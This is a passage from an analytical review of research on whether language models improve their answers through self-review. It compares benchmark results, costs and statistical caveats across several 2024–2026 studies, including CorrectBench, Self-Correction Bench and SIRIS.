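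To see whether ease of checking matters more generally, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 BBEH sub-tasks on how much reasoning they need and how easily an answer can be checked. The average gain from review correlated with both the reasoning rating (0.54) and the ease-of-checking rating (0.65), where 1 is a perfect match in rank, but not with first-pass accuracy (0.05). Logic puzzles about who lives where gained 16.2 points. Among the sub-tasks most like everyday classification, pronoun questions gained only 1.0 points and cartoon captions 0.3, while sports questions lost 2.5, sarcasm 3.4 and film recommendations 4.3. With about 40 questions per sub-task and five models, a change of three points is only about six answers, so the ordering is more informative than any single figure.

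The word games show that a review can lower scores when there is no clear standard of correctness. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to guide a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its first clues on review, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs work. The sign is imperfect, though, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

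Stav and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no self-consistency baseline. Their procedure for fixed-answer questions calls the model three times, and a vote over three independent answers might have raised accuracy as much or more.

### Gains and costs by method

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared many review methods on CorrectBench, a benchmark of about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The table shows the average change across several models, compared with a plain prompt, on the three datasets they class as commonsense reasoning. Of these, only HotpotQA normally has no fixed answer options. RCI is the "find problems" procedure that Huang and colleagues tested. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions to test its answer and then answers them.

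| Method | Outside information | CommonsenseQA | GPQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (accuracy) | No | 80.0% | 18.6% | 80.8% |
| Chain of thought, no review | No | −1.9 | −2.0 | +2.5 |
| RCI | No | −3.7 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
| Chain-of-Verification | No | −1.4 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Self-Refine | No | +1.1 | +22.1 | +4.7 |
| Reflexion without tools | No | −16.1 | +0.7 | −11.2 |
| Reflexion with tools | Yes | +2.3 | +8.3 | +7.2 |
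| RARR | Yes | +0.6 | +18.3 | +4.7 |
| RATT | Yes | +0.9 | +7.3 | −1.2 |
| CRITIC | Yes | +1.8 | – | – |

On CommonsenseQA, the best intrinsic method raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Tie and colleagues report an average gain of 0.2 points, but their average leaves out Reflexion without tools, which did worst. With it included, the average is a loss of 1.8 points.

The large gains on GPQA started from implausibly low first-answer scores. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, but the models averaged 18.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.5%. The scoring probably failed to credit many correct first answers, perhaps because of their format, so merely restating them more clearly during review would have raised the score.

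Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain little from review because they already detect and correct errors themselves. Their evidence is mainly DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because its training drew on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It was among the most accurate models before any review, and its accuracy changed little afterward. Another of their reasoning models, QwQ-32B, improved on most datasets, but its first answers scored only 63% on grade-school arithmetic and 20% on programming, so it too may have had trouble with formats. They also conclude that DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning models gain little.

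The added tokens and time are easier to establish, at least in mathematics. On 150 problems, a plain prompt averaged 791 tokens and 68.5% accuracy. Chain of thought averaged 1,804 tokens and 69.5% accuracy, RCI 1,780 and 70.2%, and Chain-of-Verification 2,019 and 75.0%. Reviews also generally lengthened response times, and DeepSeek-V3 took notably longer than the ordinary models.

Tie and colleagues recommend chain of thought as a competitive alternative to self-correction that takes little compute. It beat two of the four intrinsic methods on CommonsenseQA, but scored below the plain prompt on five of the seven datasets. Newer models tend to write out their reasoning unprompted, which may be why the instruction to do so added so little.

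### Reviews added to reasoning models in games and mathematics

*Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested two undisputed reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on an arithmetic game, word sorting, checkmate-in-one puzzles and two mathematics contests. None of these tasks has a fixed list of labels to choose from.

Four established review methods lowered the average accuracy of both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. O3-mini fell from 73% to between 49% and 72%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 69% to between 45% and 63%. One method lowered o3-mini's accuracy on the arithmetic game from 87% to exactly zero, so unreadable answers may partly explain the worst results.

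Self-Thought, the researchers' own method, has the model write an abstract description of the problem, with its variables and constraints, before it revises. Accuracy rose to 78% for o3-mini and 72% for DeepSeek-R1. The reported percentages imply that o3-mini corrected 38 wrong answers and changed 24 right ones to wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 corrected 30 and changed 22 to wrong. Neither net gain is statistically significant. The researchers report that Self-Thought matched or beat a self-consistency baseline with three or five samples. The contrast between methods suggests that rereading the problem is safer for these models than criticising the answer.

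### Do stronger models leave harder errors?

One explanation for shrinking gains is that a strong model gets the easy questions right on its first attempt, so its remaining errors are harder to correct. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls this the error depth hypothesis. Li gave 500 of the more complex GSM8K arithmetic problems to three models and asked each to verify and correct the solutions it had got wrong.

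| Model | First-pass accuracy | Errors | Errors fixed | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 | 16.7% |

Li calls the strongest model's lower rate an accuracy-correction paradox. But that model made only 30 errors, so the difference between 16.7% and 26.8% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Li also reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's errors came from faulty logic or a misread problem. The models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's percentages cannot come from all 30 of its errors, though they fit a sample as small as nine.

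The gain shrinks mostly because DeepSeek had fewer errors to correct, whether or not those errors were harder to fix. GPT-3.5's 45 corrections raised its accuracy by nine percentage points, while DeepSeek's five raised its accuracy by one. If DeepSeek had fixed errors at GPT-3.5's rate, it would have corrected eight, for a gain of 1.6 points. Neither gain accounts for right answers that a real review would have made wrong, because the answer key decided which solutions to review.

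The results on BBEH don't support the hypothesis either. Gemini 3 Pro fixed 25% of its errors there, about the same share as Flash Lite and a larger share than the other three models, although it was far more accurate than all of them before the review step.

Weak models don't reliably gain much from their own feedback, even when they are shown the correct answer before writing it. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, multiple-choice and yes/no questions. When a model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer and had it write a hint that did not reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with its hint. Accuracy rose by 4.4% on average, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

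The study used the answer key to choose the questions and inform the hints, so that figure doesn't measure intrinsic self-correction. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong and asking again produced an average gain of 2.45%. The gains were only 0.6 to 11.0 points even on yes/no questions about sports, where this message gives away the answer. With hints, reasoning models and ordinary ones gained equally on average, but the limits of 256 to 2,048 tokens may have cut off some of the reasoning models before they finished.

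### Errors in a model's own text

Another explanation is that models overlook errors in their own writing that they would catch in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's reply, with everything else unchanged, and letting the model continue. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

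The blind spot is the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. A fall from 80% to 28%, for example, is a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Most of the tests used arithmetic and mathematics, but the average was similar (62.8%) on tasks that included logical deduction and tracking objects.

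Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes to their training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning sets contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example in one set of reasoning traces contains 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%. Without any training, adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% and raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, close to DeepSeek-R1's 91%.

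If this account is right, a model trained to reason gets much of the benefit of a review in its first answer, because it starts looking for errors without the prompt that an ordinary model needs.

But the blind spot is weaker evidence about review prompts than its size suggests. A self-correction step includes an explicit request to check for errors, and neither condition in the experiment included one. Every test item also contained an error, so the experiment cannot show how often a model would reject a right answer from a user. The errors were also planted, not made by the model itself. When Tsui moved errors that models had really made into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui regards this as a lower bound on the share of errors they had the knowledge to correct.

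Models also miss many errors in other models' answers. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) examined questions that a reviewing model had answered correctly alone and another model had answered wrongly. When reviewers saw the other model's answer, they gave the right answer on only 306 of 468 mathematics questions and 218 of 493 knowledge questions. When they saw their own answers instead, they kept the right answer on 467 and 449 of those questions, respectively. The reviewers tended to accept whatever answer they saw, so presenting a model's answer as someone else's is unlikely to be a reliable way to help it catch its errors.

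### Tests on models from 2026

The same study used self-review as a control on 500 mathematics and 500 knowledge questions. Reviewing its own answers changed each model's score by at most five questions. The two scores were 414 and 416 in one case, and 318 and 313 in another. Similarly, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed no gain on multiple-choice rationales.

Other recent tests found larger effects. In *SIRIS* (2026), thirteen models decided whether to keep or abandon a research recommendation when the simulator behind it contained an error. After a review turn, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors (p = 0.001), while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors. The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by restoring sound recommendations they had abandoned at first, which corrected their initial tendency to reject too many recommendations. For most of the other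 models, the review also brought accuracy on sound and unsound recommendations closer together.

*SciΠvot* (2026) tested five models on decisions at turning points in scientific projects. The models weren't told whether their answers were right, but they could read more of the project files during each review, so they may have had more information than at first. The first review fixed 422 answers and broke 302, raising average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. These figures imply that there were about 2,500 answers, and that the review fixed about 28% of the wrong ones and broke about 31% of the right ones. As on HLE, the gain depended on low initial accuracy. A second review lowered the average to 42.3%. One model, Terra, rose from 29.2% to 52.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.7% after the second.

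The most favourable result on a labelling task comes from *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tests the classification of astronomical events. After a second pass, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% accuracy with its reasoning mode on or off, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. The published p-values correspond to 10 corrected answers with reasoning and 15 without. The percentages suggest a test of only 35 items, which would put first-pass accuracy at about 51% with reasoning and 37% without. Opus 4.7 therefore made fewer errors at first when it reasoned, but it still corrected some on the second pass. GPT-5.4's changes were not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed no outcomes.
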